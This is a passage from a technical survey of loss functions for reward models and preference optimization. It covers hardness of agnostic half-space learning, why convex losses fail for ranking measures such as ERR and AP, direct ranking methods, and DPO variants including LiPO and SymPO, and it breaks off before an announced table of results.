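An improper learner may return any classifier, such as a neural network. Tiegel (2022) proves in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* that this freedom does not help in the worst case if certain lattice problems used in cryptography are hard. For every efficient algorithm, there is then some distribution on which it does not do noticeably better than a coin flip, even though opt is close to zero. Efficient algorithms do exist if opt is below roughly log d/d, where d is the number of features. A larger network therefore may not solve the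 problem, because it may represent a good ranker that no efficient training method can find.

If the features follow a standard Gaussian distribution, an algorithm can reach error opt + ε in time d^(O(1/ε²)). This is polynomial in d for a fixed ε, but the exponent is of order 100 for ε = 0.1. Tiegel shows that the dependence on ε cannot be much better. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, assuming that Learning with Errors, the problem of recovering a secret from noisy linear equations, is hard.

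These Gaussian results allow the half-space a constant term, which a reward model lacks. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) shows that, under the same kind of assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error of opt + 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c) for any c > 0, even without a constant term. The theorem concerns very large d. For d = 4,096, 1/√(log d) is still about 0.35, so the theorem does not rule out good results at practical sizes.

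### What well-behaved features make possible

Efficient algorithms can do much better if they only need to reach a constant multiple of opt. Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, prove this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on a sigmoid loss. They assume that the features have mean zero and equal variance in every direction, and that their density is neither too concentrated nor too thin near the origin. Gaussian features and some heavy-tailed ones meet these conditions.

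The algorithm rescales the weight vector to length 1 after every step. For a suitable sharpness, every point where the gradient nearly vanishes lies close to the best direction or its opposite. The algorithm therefore keeps all the weight vectors it visits and selects the one with the lowest 0-1 error on fresh data. If the loss is too sharp, only examples near the boundary affect the gradient, and those may all be mislabeled. The right sharpness depends on opt, which is unknown, so the algorithm repeats the procedure for several values.

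They also prove that the non-convexity is necessary. With Gaussian features, some labels far from the origin can be flipped so that minimizing any convex loss gives an error of at least a constant times opt√(log(1/opt)). The ratio of this bound to opt grows as opt shrinks, and the gap is wider for features with heavier tails. Unlike the earlier counterexamples, this one uses features that are as regular as possible, and the same noise works against every convex loss.

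The one-feature data fall outside the theorem because their features take only a few values. The last step of the algorithm would still help, because comparing w = −1.9 with its opposite on held-out pairs shows errors of 90% and 10%. The constants in the proof are also impractical. For Gaussian features, the guarantee is meaningful only if fewer than about one label in a billion is wrong. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025), which treats models that use few of the available features, has a similar limit of one label in 2³². These theorems show which methods can work in principle, but give little indication of how much noise those methods tolerate in practice.

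The optimally predictable case is easier. Massart noise means that some half-space agrees with every majority and each minority's share stays below a fixed bound less than one half. Diakonikolas and Tzamos's group had shown earlier that, under Massart noise and with well-behaved features, the gradient of any sufficiently sharp sigmoid loss points towards the best half-space. Sharpening the loss is therefore safer when the class contains a perfect ranker than in the agnostic case.

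Convex losses also have guarantees for well-behaved features. Frei, Cao and Gu (2020), in *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins*, bound the error of gradient descent on the logistic or hinge loss by roughly

opt/γ + (share of examples within γ of the best boundary),

for whichever γ gives the lowest total. If that share is proportional to γ, the best choice is γ ≈ √opt, and the bound is of order √opt. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an opt of 1% gives 10%. In the one-feature example, γ must be at most 0.05 to keep the common pairs out of the second term, so the first is already at least 2 and the bound is useless.

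Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022), in *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, show that √opt is the right order for the logistic loss. They construct well-behaved features in two dimensions on which the logistic minimizer's error is at least √opt/(60π). This bound exceeds opt only when opt is below about 0.003%. If the density of the features also changes smoothly with direction, the minimizer's error is again about a constant times opt, up to a logarithmic factor.

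They also give a two-stage method that does not need the extra smoothness. It fits a logistic regression, then runs SGD on max(0, −u), starting from the logistic solution and restricting the weights. The second loss ignores every correctly ranked example, however small the margin, and would be useless on its own because w = 0 gives zero loss. With the warm start and the restriction, the error is at most about opt · log(1/opt) + ε. Both stages are convex, and the number of samples grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ for the sigmoid method.

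Newer work relaxes the assumptions about features. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) handles binary features. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) reaches opt + O(ε) with a classifier that also resists small changes to its input, but the number of samples it needs has an exponent of about 1/ε².

### From half-spaces to networks

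These theorems apply most directly to a linear reward head on frozen features, and even then a developer would have to check that the features are well behaved. Training a whole network is non-convex with any loss, so the logistic loss no longer has its main computational advantage. A network large enough to fit every training label can also bring both the logistic and the 0-1 loss close to zero on the training set. The choice of loss then affects which mistaken labels the network learns and how it ranks new pairs, but the half-space results don't cover either effect.

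Part of the annealing analysis carries over to DPO. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every score difference is zero and the first gradient step has the same direction under the logistic and sigmoid losses. If the score differences then grow, a sigmoid loss with a fixed temperature becomes sharper relative to them, which amounts to annealing without a schedule. SGD may also smooth the loss. *Using Stochastic Gradient Descent to Smooth Nonconvex Functions* (2023) analyzes SGD's noise as an implicit form of graduated optimization.

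A warm start from a logistic fit helps when that fit is roughly right, because it puts most pairs on the correct side before a bounded loss reduces the influence of the others. If the fit has the wrong sign, the warm start preserves the error, as the concave-convex procedure did.

Restarts are a safeguard that takes little compute for small models, but their success depends on the scale of the starting weights. If the starting value of w is drawn from a standard normal distribution, w clears the barrier in the one-feature example 3% of the time at k = 1 and 42% of the time at k = 10. A sharper loss therefore makes restarts more effective here, but it does not improve a single run that starts near zero. The developer should choose among the runs by pairwise error on held-out comparisons, since a lower surrogate loss does not always mean fewer mistakes.

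A third option is to add a little logistic loss to the sigmoid loss. This restores the gradient on badly misranked pairs, but it also makes the penalty on those pairs unbounded again. In the one-feature example with k = 1, the mixture's global minimum has the correct sign only if the logistic share is below about 8%, and gradient descent from zero moves toward the wrong sign whatever the logistic share.

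*FocalPO* (2025) reaches a similar compromise by multiplying DPO's loss by p^γ, where p is the model's probability for the preferred response. The resulting loss, −p^γ log p, is bounded, but it peaks at p = e^(−1/γ) and falls as p drops below that. Gradient descent therefore lowers p even further for pairs below the peak. For γ = 1, this affects every pair with p under 37%. For γ = 0.05, the threshold is about two in a billion, and the loss behaves almost like DPO's.

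## Losses over whole rankings: why convex ones fail, and direct optimization

The losses considered so far are computed on one pair of responses at a time. But developers often sample four or eight responses to a prompt and have annotators or another model rate them all. A loss can then depend on the whole ranking and, for example, penalize mistakes near the top more than mistakes near the bottom.

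### Five measures of a ranking

Search engineers developed most of the measures in use.

- **Pairwise disagreement** is the number of stated preferences that the ranking reverses, or their total weight if some count more than others.
- **AUC** is the chance that a random useful item scores above a random useless one, with half credit for ties.
- **Average precision** (AP) looks at each useful item in turn, takes the share of useful items among those ranked at or above it, and averages these shares.
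- **Expected reciprocal rank** (ERR) imagines a reader who goes down the list and stops at the first satisfactory item. An item with grade g on a scale up to G satisfies the reader with probability (2^g − 1)/2^G, and ERR is the average of 1/position at the stopping point (zero if the reader never stops).
- **Normalized discounted cumulative gain** (NDCG) adds up (2^g − 1)/log₂(1 + k) over the items, where k is an item's position. It then divides by the highest total that any order could reach.

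Suppose responses A and B are useful (grade 1) and C and D are not (grade 0). The table compares two rankings.

| Measure | C, A, B, D | A, C, D, B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the wrong order | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AP | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| ERR | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| NDCG | 0.69 | 0.88 |

The two rankings are equally good under disagreement and AUC. The second, which has a useful response at the top, is better under the other three measures.

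### Disagreement over a list

*The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2013) proves that finding the scores with the lowest expected disagreement is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from majority cycles, because the best order has to break every cycle with the least total disagreement. Algorithms can minimize most convex functions in polynomial time, so a convex surrogate that always led to the best order would solve an NP-hard problem efficiently, which is impossible unless P = NP.

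This argument matters only for long lists, since a computer can check all 40,320 possible orders of eight responses. But the usual convex losses also fail on short lists with no cycles, where the best order is obvious. Duchi and colleagues define a low-noise condition using the lead of one item over another, which is the weight of the preferences for the first minus the weight of those for the second. If i leads j and j leads k, then i's lead over k must be at least the sum of those two leads. The following comparisons meet this condition.

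| Pair | Comparisons | Prefer the first response | Lead | Fitted score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0.87 |
| B and C | 10 | 6 | 2 | −0.38 |
| A and C | 100 | 60 | 20 | 0.49 |

Every majority agrees with the order A, B, C, yet minimizing the logistic loss ranks C above B. The hundred comparisons between A and C keep their scores about half a point apart, while B's lopsided loss to A pushes B further below A. The low-noise condition concerns leads, but the logistic fit depends on log-odds and on how often each pair is compared. If annotators had compared the three pairs equally often, the low-noise condition would have guaranteed the right order.

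Duchi and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. Any loss that sums a convex function of the score differences, weighted by some function of each preference's strength, fails on some low-noise distribution. They prove the same result for losses that require a larger margin for stronger preferences.

Their remedy is to average the labels before computing the loss. Let s_ij be the average weight of the preferences for i over j, and let r_i be the score of response i. The new loss is

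Σ max(0, s_ij − s_ji) · φ(r_i − r_j),

summed over all ordered pairs. Only the majority side of each pair contributes, with a weight equal to its lead. In the example the weights are 8, 2 and 20, all in favor of A, B, C, and the logistic version approaches zero only under that order. Duchi and colleagues show that the loss is consistent if the majorities contain no cycle and φ is convex and nonincreasing with a negative slope at zero.

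Weighting each pair by its lead also suits a restricted class better than a plain majority vote on each pair. Any order of the three responses disagrees with at least 45 of the 120 labels, and each pair it gets wrong adds that pair's lead to the total. The leads are therefore the right weights, whereas a plain vote would weight each pair by its number of comparisons. But the loss is still convex, so minimizing it gives the wrong sign in the one-feature example, where annotators were unanimous.

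Averaging requires several judgments of the same prompt, so it can't be used on a dataset with only one comparison per prompt. Duchi and colleagues compute the loss on every group of k judgments of a query and average the results. For a fixed class of scoring functions, their convergence theorem allows k to grow with the number of judgments n, but more slowly than √n.

### A target that single comparisons cannot reveal

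Cheng and Duchi reach a similar conclusion for another way of turning comparisons into a ranking. For each response j, they calculate the share of j's losses that are to i. The target score of i is the sum of these shares over all j. In the earlier example, where B beats C by 95 to 5 but loses narrowly to A, the targets are 1.30 for A, 1.14 for B and 0.55 for C. The target order therefore puts A first, although a logistic fit puts B first.

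They prove that with three or more responses, no convex loss on single comparisons is consistent for this target order. Regression on grouped comparisons is consistent if each group has at least as many comparisons as there are responses. They compute the same shares from each group's observed wins and losses, then fit the scores to the totals by squared loss. They skip any group in which some response never loses, because the shares would be undefined.

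This works because the squared loss is lowest at the average of its targets. Given how many times j loses in a group, the expected share of those losses to i is the true share, so the average target is correct. A single comparison records only a winner and a loser, so it doesn't provide such a share.

Using the minimum group size can waste most of the data. If each group in the example has three comparisons, each of the three responses loses exactly once in only about 18% of groups, and the regression discards the other groups.

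### Why average precision and reciprocal rank rule out convex losses

Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari, in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking*, prove the broader result that no convex function of the scores is calibrated for AP, ERR or pairwise disagreement, even when the model can give each response any score. They assume nothing about the form of the loss beyond convexity, and their proof does not rely on P ≠ NP.

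In this example, an ambiguous prompt has three responses. With probability 7/12, the user has one meaning in mind, and responses 1 and 2 are useful. With probability 5/12, the user means something else, and only response 3 is useful. The expected ERR of each order is as follows.

| Order | Expected ERR |
|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 or 2, 3, 1 | 0.444 |
| 1, 2, 3 or 2, 1, 3 | 0.434 |
| 3, 1, 2 or 3, 2, 1 | 0.403 |

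The best rankings cover both meanings early, so they put response 3 second. The scores (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1) produce the two best rankings. The average of these scores is (1, 1, 1), which ties all three responses, and breaking the tie at random gives an expected ERR of only 0.427.

A convex loss cannot reproduce this pattern. If two score vectors are nearly optimal for a convex loss, so is every point on the straight line between them. If one vector ranks response 1 above response 2 and the other ranks 2 above 1, the two responses must have equal scores somewhere on that line. Response 3 is then above both, below both or tied with them, and each case allows an order that is not optimal. Low surrogate risk under a convex loss therefore cannot guarantee the best ERR.

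AP fails for the opposite reason, because it favors lists that keep responses to the same meaning together. If the two meanings have probabilities 8/13 and 5/13, the orders 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 are both optimal, with an expected AP of 0.744, while the order between them, 1, 3, 2, has an expected AP of 0.705. For pairwise disagreement, Calauzènes and colleagues use a majority cycle.

The ERR result depends on the two meanings, because they make the usefulness of one response informative about the usefulness of another. Duchi and colleagues show that if the responses' grades are independent, the best order for ERR sorts the responses by their expected chance of satisfying the reader. In that case, convex losses can be consistent.

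### Where convex losses work

AUC is a more favorable case. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, study pairs made of one positive and one negative example, drawn independently. Let η(x) be the probability that x is positive. The odds that x is the positive member of a pair, and x′ the negative one, are

η(x)(1 − η(x′)) : η(x′)(1 − η(x)).

The log of these odds is the log-odds of η(x) minus the log-odds of η(x′), so the pairs follow a Bradley-Terry model, and minimizing the logistic loss gives the right order. The score difference that minimizes the exponential loss is half as large, and a scalar score can also reproduce it.

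The hinge loss is calibrated on each pair but inconsistent for AUC. Suppose three equally frequent responses are acceptable to 40%, 50% and 70% of raters. The hinge loss on each pair is lowest when the scores differ by 1, but, as before, three scores cannot all differ by 1. The expected loss over all pairs is lowest only when the first two responses get the same score and the third scores one point higher, so the ranking does not distinguish 40% from 50%. Gao and Zhou prove that a convex, nonincreasing loss with a negative slope at zero is consistent if it is differentiable everywhere. The squared hinge meets this condition, although the three scores cannot match its best difference on every pair either.

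The independence of the two examples is essential. *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Loss Minimization* (Dembczyński, Kotłowski and Hüllermeier, 2012) studies lists whose items may be useful or useless together, as with the ambiguous prompt. The log-odds of the mixed pairs then need not add up, and the usual pairwise losses are inconsistent. A separate logistic regression on each item is consistent. The probability that i is useful and j is not, minus the probability of the reverse, equals the difference between their individual probabilities of being useful, so ranking items by those individual probabilities minimizes the expected number of mistakes. If lists carry different weights, the regression must use them too. Dembczyński and colleagues bound the excess ranking loss by a constant times the square root of the excess logistic loss, where the constant grows with the length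 of the list.

For NDCG, an item's expected contribution at position k is its expected normalized gain divided by log₂(1 + k), so sorting the items by expected normalized gain gives the best order. Fitting that quantity with a squared loss is therefore consistent.

*On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility*, by Calauzènes and Usunier, shows that if some convex loss is calibrated for a ranking measure, then fitting a suitable utility for each item with squared loss is calibrated too. In these cases, it always works to define an item's utility as minus the total loss of all rankings that put that item first. More elaborate convex losses may learn faster from limited data, but with unlimited data and unrestricted scores they are not calibrated for any additional ranking measures.

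This equivalence does not extend to restricted classes. In the one-feature example, the squared loss, like every other calibrated convex loss, selected the wrong sign. A DPO policy is further restricted because its probabilities must sum to one, so its log-ratio scores can't all be positive. Regression on ratings between 0 and 1 may therefore have target scores that no policy can produce. Subtracting a constant for each prompt would remove this particular conflict.

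### The cost of the remaining measures

A measure has no calibrated convex loss exactly when, for some distribution, its optimal rankings are disconnected, meaning that swapping neighboring items one at a time cannot lead from one optimal ranking to another without passing through a worse one. For the ambiguous prompt, for example, if response 1 changes from slightly more useful than response 2 to slightly less useful, the best order jumps from 1, 3, 2 to 2, 3, 1. The best scores must then jump too, even if usefulness changes smoothly with the prompt.

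Calauzènes and Usunier prove that any calibrated surrogate for such a measure must have poor local valleys on a non-negligible set of distributions if both the surrogate and its slope are bounded. They sampled distributions uniformly to see how common the problem is for ERR itself. With eight items, nearly 70% of distributions had several local minima, and some had as many as 23. With four items, a quarter of the suboptimal minima lost more than 10% of the range between the best and worst rankings. Real preferences are not uniformly random, so these figures are better evidence about ERR than about any particular dataset.

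Another option is to learn more than one score per item. Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2018), in *Sharp Analysis of Learning with Discrete Losses*, analyze a least-squares method that is consistent for any finite loss. For m items, NDCG needs m scores and a sort. Disagreement needs m(m − 1)/2 scores (28 for eight items), and AP needs m(m + 1)/2 (36 for eight items). Turning those scores into a ranking requires solving a feedback-arc-set problem for disagreement and a quadratic assignment problem for AP, both hard for long lists. Exhaustive search is feasible for eight items, but the result is a ranking procedure, not a scalar reward that reinforcement learning could maximize.

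Some inconsistency may do little harm. Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin (2018), in *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates*, calculate how far a simple method with one score per item can fall short in AP. For five items, perfect minimization guarantees an AP within about 0.08 of the best possible, and the gap grows with the length of the list. They also find that, beyond this gap, the guarantee improves faster than that of the consistent method, so a developer with limited data could reasonably prefer the simpler one.

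### Direct optimization

Direct methods are designed to follow the gradient of the ranking measure itself. The measure is flat almost everywhere, so each method needs a way to produce a useful gradient.

**Direct loss minimization**, due to McAllester and colleagues, changes the prediction instead of smoothing the loss. Let S(σ) be the model's score for a whole ranking σ, linear in the weights, and let L(σ) be its loss. The method finds the ranking σ̂ with the highest score and the ranking σ_ε with the highest value of S(σ) + εL(σ), which is biased towards bad rankings. The gradient of the expected loss is

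lim (ε → 0) E[∇S(σ_ε) − ∇S(σ̂)]/ε,

so each update moves the weights towards σ̂ and away from σ_ε.

To derive this, let F be the expected maximum of S(σ) + εL(σ) over σ. Its derivative in ε at zero is the expected loss of σ̂, and its derivative in the weights is the expected value of ∇S(σ_ε). Differentiating F in both variables gives the same result in either order, and equating the two expressions gives the formula above. The formula requires a smooth distribution of inputs, so that a small change in the weights changes the predictions on only a few of them.

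For a single pair, if the score of an order is half its score difference, σ_ε differs from σ̂ only when the model ranks the pair correctly by less than ε, so the update is the gradient of a ramp loss of width ε. The identity is exact in the limit, but it does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches a global minimum, and the earlier ramp loss examples show that it can fail to.

**Smoothed ranks** replace an item's position with a differentiable estimate. SoftRank adds Gaussian noise to the scores and maximizes the expected NDCG. ApproxNDCG estimates the rank of item i as

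1 + Σ_j σ((r_j − r_i)/T), summed over j ≠ i, with σ the logistic function,

and inserts this value into the NDCG formula. If every pair of scores in a list of eight differs by at least 0.1 and T = 0.01, each estimated rank is within 0.0004 of the true one. The gradients follow from the chain rule, since raising r_j increases the estimated rank of i at a rate of σ′((r_j − r_i)/T)/T. With one useful and one useless response, the estimated rank of the useful one is 1 plus the sigmoid loss. ApproxNDCG therefore has the same small gradients on badly misranked pairs, and annealing T has the same benefits and risks as before.

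Calauzènes and Usunier use Gumbel instead of Gaussian noise. The order of the noisy scores then follows the Plackett-Luce model, which picks the top item with probability proportional to e^r, removes it and repeats. If ranking σ has probability P(σ) and loss L(σ), the smoothed loss is Σ L(σ)P(σ) and its gradient is Σ L(σ)P(σ)∇log P(σ). For two responses and the 0-1 loss, the smoothed loss is the sigmoid loss at T = 1. Calauzènes and Usunier prove that the smoothed loss is calibrated for every ranking measure, including ERR and AP.

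Calibration again does not guarantee that optimization reaches the minimum. On the ambiguous prompt, exact gradient descent from equal scores always gives responses 1 and 2 the same score, because they are interchangeable. It therefore ends with response 3 last and an ERR of 0.434, when 0.444 is possible. Random noise could break the tie. In experiments on distributions with several local minima, Calauzènes and Usunier found that starting near zero worked best, but some runs still ended in a poor local minimum.

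**LambdaRank**, developed by Burges and colleagues, began as an update rule with no explicit loss. For each pair in which i has the better label, it raises r_i and lowers r_j in proportion to

Δ_ij · σ(−(r_i − r_j)).

The first factor, Δ_ij, is how much the measure would change if the two items swapped places in the current ranking. For DCG, which is NDCG before normalization, Δ_ij is |G_i − G_j| · |1/D_i − 1/D_j|, where G = 2^label − 1 and D is the logarithmic discount at the item's current position. The second factor is the gradient of the logistic loss.

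Later work identified a loss behind this rule, Σ Δ_ij log(1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j))), and connected it to a bound on the DCG shortfall of the current ranking, which is at most the sum of Δ_ij over its misordered pairs. The bound holds because swapping the best item into first place raises the DCG by exactly the Δ of the swapped pair, and the sum over the remaining misordered pairs does not grow. Repeating this down the list sorts it completely. For the ranking C, A, B, D in the opening example, the shortfall is 0.50 and the bound is 0.87. Since the logistic loss on a misordered pair is at least log 2, dividing the LambdaRank loss by log 2 also gives an upper bound on the shortfall.

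This bound uses weights from the current ranking. The weights change when the scores change, so a step that lowers the loss with the old weights may raise it with the new ones. The evidence that LambdaRank reaches a local optimum of NDCG is empirical. Researchers perturbed trained models in random directions and found no improvement. With only two responses, the position factor is the same in either order, so the method becomes a logistic loss weighted by the difference in gains. It then has the weaknesses of any convex loss in a restricted class.

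**Differentiable sorting** replaces each comparison in a sorting algorithm with a soft one. Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*, use an odd-even network, which sorts K scores in K layers by comparing neighbors. Where the ordinary algorithm keeps the smaller of a and b, the soft version takes

a · h(b − a) + b · (1 − h(b − a)),

with h rising smoothly from 0 to 1. The larger value has a matching formula. Multiplying the layers together gives a matrix whose entries act as the probabilities that each response holds each rank, and their diffNDCG loss uses this matrix in place of hard positions.

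The chosen h approaches its limits slowly, so badly misranked responses keep some influence on training. Its slope is 1 at zero and still 0.0025 at −5, where a sigmoid equally steep at zero has a slope of about 10⁻⁸. For two responses, if the matrix averages the gains, the loss is a constant plus a multiple of 1 − h(u), where u is the margin. This bounded loss satisfies the symmetry condition, so it tolerates uniform label flips.

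### Ranked lists for language models

*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) applies this family of losses to language models. It uses DPO's score and shows that several existing methods optimize standard ranking losses. DPO uses the logistic loss, SLiC uses the hinge loss, and PRO and the list version of DPO maximize the Plackett-Luce likelihood of the observed ranking.

The LiPO paper proposes LiPO-λ, which uses the LambdaRank weights. The Plackett-Luce likelihood depends only on the order of the labels, so it treats a list rated 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 like one rated 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. LiPO-λ gives the pair of top and bottom responses about 50 times as much weight in the first list as in the second, if the model currently ranks both lists the same way. The weights also depend on position. In a list of eight, a pair at ranks 1 and 2 counts about 21 times as much as a pair at ranks 7 and 8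 with the same difference in gain.

For the main experiments, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large (770 million parameters) on Reddit summaries and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They sampled eight responses per prompt, and an 11-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons estimated each response's chance of beating each of the others. A response's label was its average chance of winning, a form of Borda count. They compared two pointwise losses, the pairwise logistic and hinge losses, the Plackett-Luce likelihood, a softmax cross-entropy and LiPO-λ. The pairwise methods trained on all pairs in each list, which worked better than sampling one pair at a time, so LiPO-λ did not simply benefit from seeing more data.

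LiPO-λ clearly outperformed the DPO variants and SLiC. In a separate comparison of list sizes, pairwise DPO, list DPO and LiPO-λ all improved with lists longer than two, but LiPO-λ gained the most and improved with every increase in length. A further test on OpenAssistant, which contains human rankings, supported the result. These findings warrant some caution because Liu and colleagues selected each run's checkpoint by its win rate according to the same model that had labeled the responses. This favors losses that closely fit that model's labels, whether or not people agree with them.

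The impossibility theorems do not explain LiPO-λ's advantage. In the main experiments, each response in a given list has one fixed label, so the loss does not have to average over conflicting labels. Sorting by label is optimal for NDCG, and with unrestricted scores the pairwise logistic loss would find the same order. The advantage must come from the limits of the policy, the finite data or the optimization. LiPO-λ's weights plausibly help a limited policy by focusing its capacity on the top of the list. They cannot correct biased labels, so if the win-rate labels rank the wrong response first, LiPO-λ learns that order too.

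Zhou and colleagues' Direct Ranking Preference Optimization (DRPO) combines diffNDCG with a new score. The score uses the average log-probability per token, without a reference policy, and adds a term that increases by a constant τ with each step down the labeled ranking, so the better response must overcome a margin proportional to the difference in rank. A second adjustment tracks the average log-probability of past responses at the same rank. They report that DRPO outperformed existing methods, and that the sorting network did better than other differentiable sorts. The new score also consistently beat DPO's log-ratio, so at least part of the improvement comes from changing the score and is not evidence for optimizing NDCG.

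*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes two related methods, OPO, which also optimizes NDCG, and LIRE, which turns the list into a probability distribution and uses rewards to guide the policy directly. Other successors have returned to convex losses over the list. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) assigns each response a target probability and minimizes the cross-entropy between these targets and a softmax of the policy's scores. It also mixes several criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, with adjustable weights. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends list-based training to distributional robustness, which aims to protect a policy against changes in the data.

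Cross-entropy is a convex list loss, and an unrestricted policy that minimizes it reproduces the average of the annotators' target distributions. It therefore ranks the responses by average p\*. This order is right for any measure whose utility is p\*, but on the ambiguous prompt it may not produce the mixed list that ERR rewards. When there are two responses and the preferred one has all of the target probability, the loss is exactly DPO's, so a limited policy can make the same mistakes as before.

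## Choosing the loss in reward modelling and preference optimization

A developer who trains on pairs still has to choose the function φ. Most choose the logistic loss, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry loss as the default objective for reward models. Many papers report a loss that beats it, but their comparisons often change something else, such as the score, the value of β or the amount of tuning.

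### A recipe that covers DPO, IPO, SLiC and SimPO

In 2024, Tang and colleagues showed how to use any binary classification loss φ for offline preference optimization. They apply φ to u, the label times β times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios of policy to reference policy. They prove that the policy with the lowest loss is also the best KL-regularized policy for a reward that minimizes the same φ. The proof rewrites a reward as a log-ratio, so it requires a policy class that can represent the best policy for that reward.

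DPO is the logistic case. The other three methods have different loss shapes or scores:

- IPO squares the gap between the log-ratio difference and a target of 1/(2β).
- SLiC uses the hinge loss. Its original version compares plain log-probabilities without a reference policy, and adds a term that raises the likelihood of the preferred response.
- SimPO keeps the logistic loss but drops the reference policy. Its score is the average log-probability per token, and it subtracts a margin γ from the score difference.

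A comparison of DPO with SLiC or SimPO therefore changes the score along with the loss.

The table shows the slope of each loss for a pair, relative to its slope for a tie. Common optimizers such as Adam rescale the overall size of the gradient, so these ratios matter more than the raw slopes.

| Loss | Pull at u = −5 | Pull at u = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 148 | 0.01 |
| Squared (IPO) | 6 | −4 |
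| Logistic (DPO) | 2.0 | 0.01 |
| Logistic with a margin of 1 (SimPO) | 1.4 | 0.02 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 | 0 |
| Savage | 0.05 | 0.0004 |
| Sigmoid | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ramp from u = −1 to u = 1 | 0 | 0 |

The convex losses have at least as large a gradient on a badly misranked pair as on a tie, and all of them select the wrong sign in the one-feature example. The bounded losses have almost no gradient on a badly misranked pair. IPO's negative entry means that its gradient reduces the margin of a confidently correct pair towards the target.

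### The same β means different things

For small score differences, Tang and colleagues approximate each loss by a straight line plus a quadratic term. The line moves the policy towards the preferred responses, and the quadratic term holds it near the reference policy. The strength of the quadratic term relative to the line is β · φ″(0)/|φ′(0)|, which is β for the squared and exponential losses, β/2 for the logistic and Savage losses, and zero for the sigmoid loss. The sigmoid loss therefore has no quadratic term to keep the policy near the reference at the start of training.

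The losses also differ in where they reach their minimum. If annotators split 70 to 30, DPO stops at a log-ratio difference of 0.85/β, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The sigmoid loss keeps falling as the difference grows, whatever β is, so a developer who uses it must limit the policy's movement another way, such as stopping early. The ramp loss reaches its minimum at u = 1, which is a difference of 1/β, so β still has an effect.

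Tang and colleagues tested six losses on summarization. An 11-billion-parameter model relabeled the comparisons and judged the results. For each loss, they swept β and evaluated a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. The losses reached similar best win rates at similar distances from the reference policy, but at different values of β. Win rates peaked near β = 1 for the squared and truncated squared losses, and near 10 for most of the others. The exponential loss's win rate peaked near 10 even though its quadratic term is as strong as the squared loss's, so the quadratic approximation near zero does not fully explain the difference.

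In a second test, Tang and colleagues used the original human labels and a different judge, and the six losses again performed about equally. One of the six was the Savage loss, which they list as convex although it is bounded and therefore not convex. These results showed no sign that it did better or worse than the convex losses.

The scale of β also depends on how the score is defined. *When Data is the Algorithm*, a 2025 study of preference datasets, used length-normalized DPO with β = 5 for most of its models. For two responses of 200 tokens each, this is equivalent to β = 0.025 on the unnormalized log-ratios.

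### Symmetric losses on noisy preferences

Nishimori and colleagues apply symmetric losses, which tolerate uniform label flips, to the DPO score and call the method SymPO. They also prove that optimizing a rank-preserving reward with a KL penalty gives a policy with a higher average true reward than the reference policy. A reward is rank-preserving if it correctly orders any two responses with different true rewards. The theorem assumes that the reference policy gives every response some probability and that the responses are not all equally good.

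Average true reward increases because the new policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), which is larger for responses with higher true reward. The factor and the true reward are therefore positively correlated under the reference policy, and the gain in average true reward equals their covariance. The theorem guarantees some improvement, but not a particular amount.

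According to a second theorem, minimizing any classification-calibrated loss yields a rank-preserving reward, provided that the majority always prefers the response with the higher true reward and every pair can occur in the data. But the proof applies calibration to each pair separately, and there may be no scalar reward that minimizes the loss on every pair at once. The earlier example, with majorities of 55% for A over B, 95% for B over C and 60% for A over C, satisfies both assumptions, yet minimizing the logistic loss ranks B first. Minimizing the hinge loss can fail to preserve the ranking even when annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, because it may give the same score to responses with different true rewards.

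The conclusion does hold for the sigmoid and ramp losses if the scores are unrestricted, by the earlier scaling argument. The theorem therefore supports the two losses that Nishimori and colleagues recommend, but not calibrated losses in general, and it gives no guarantee for a restricted policy class.

Nishimori and colleagues argue that randomly swapping the two responses in a pair turns one-sided errors into uniform ones, and they mention annotators who favor GPT-4 over an older model. The argument works only if the errors are unrelated to the responses' content. Suppose GPT-4 wrote the first response in every pair and was better in 80% of them. Annotators label those pairs correctly but mislabel half of the rest, so 10% of all labels are wrong. A reward function that always scores GPT-4's style higher agrees with 90% of the labels, as many as a perfect ranker. Swapping the responses does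 not change this, because each response keeps its style. Nishimori and colleagues leave errors that depend on the pair to future work.

### What the SymPO experiments show

In the first experiment, Nishimori and colleagues trained reward models on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, where a larger digit has a higher reward. They drew 10,000 training labels from a Bradley-Terry model, flipped a share of them, and trained a convolutional network for 100 epochs. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs at picking the larger digit in test pairs.

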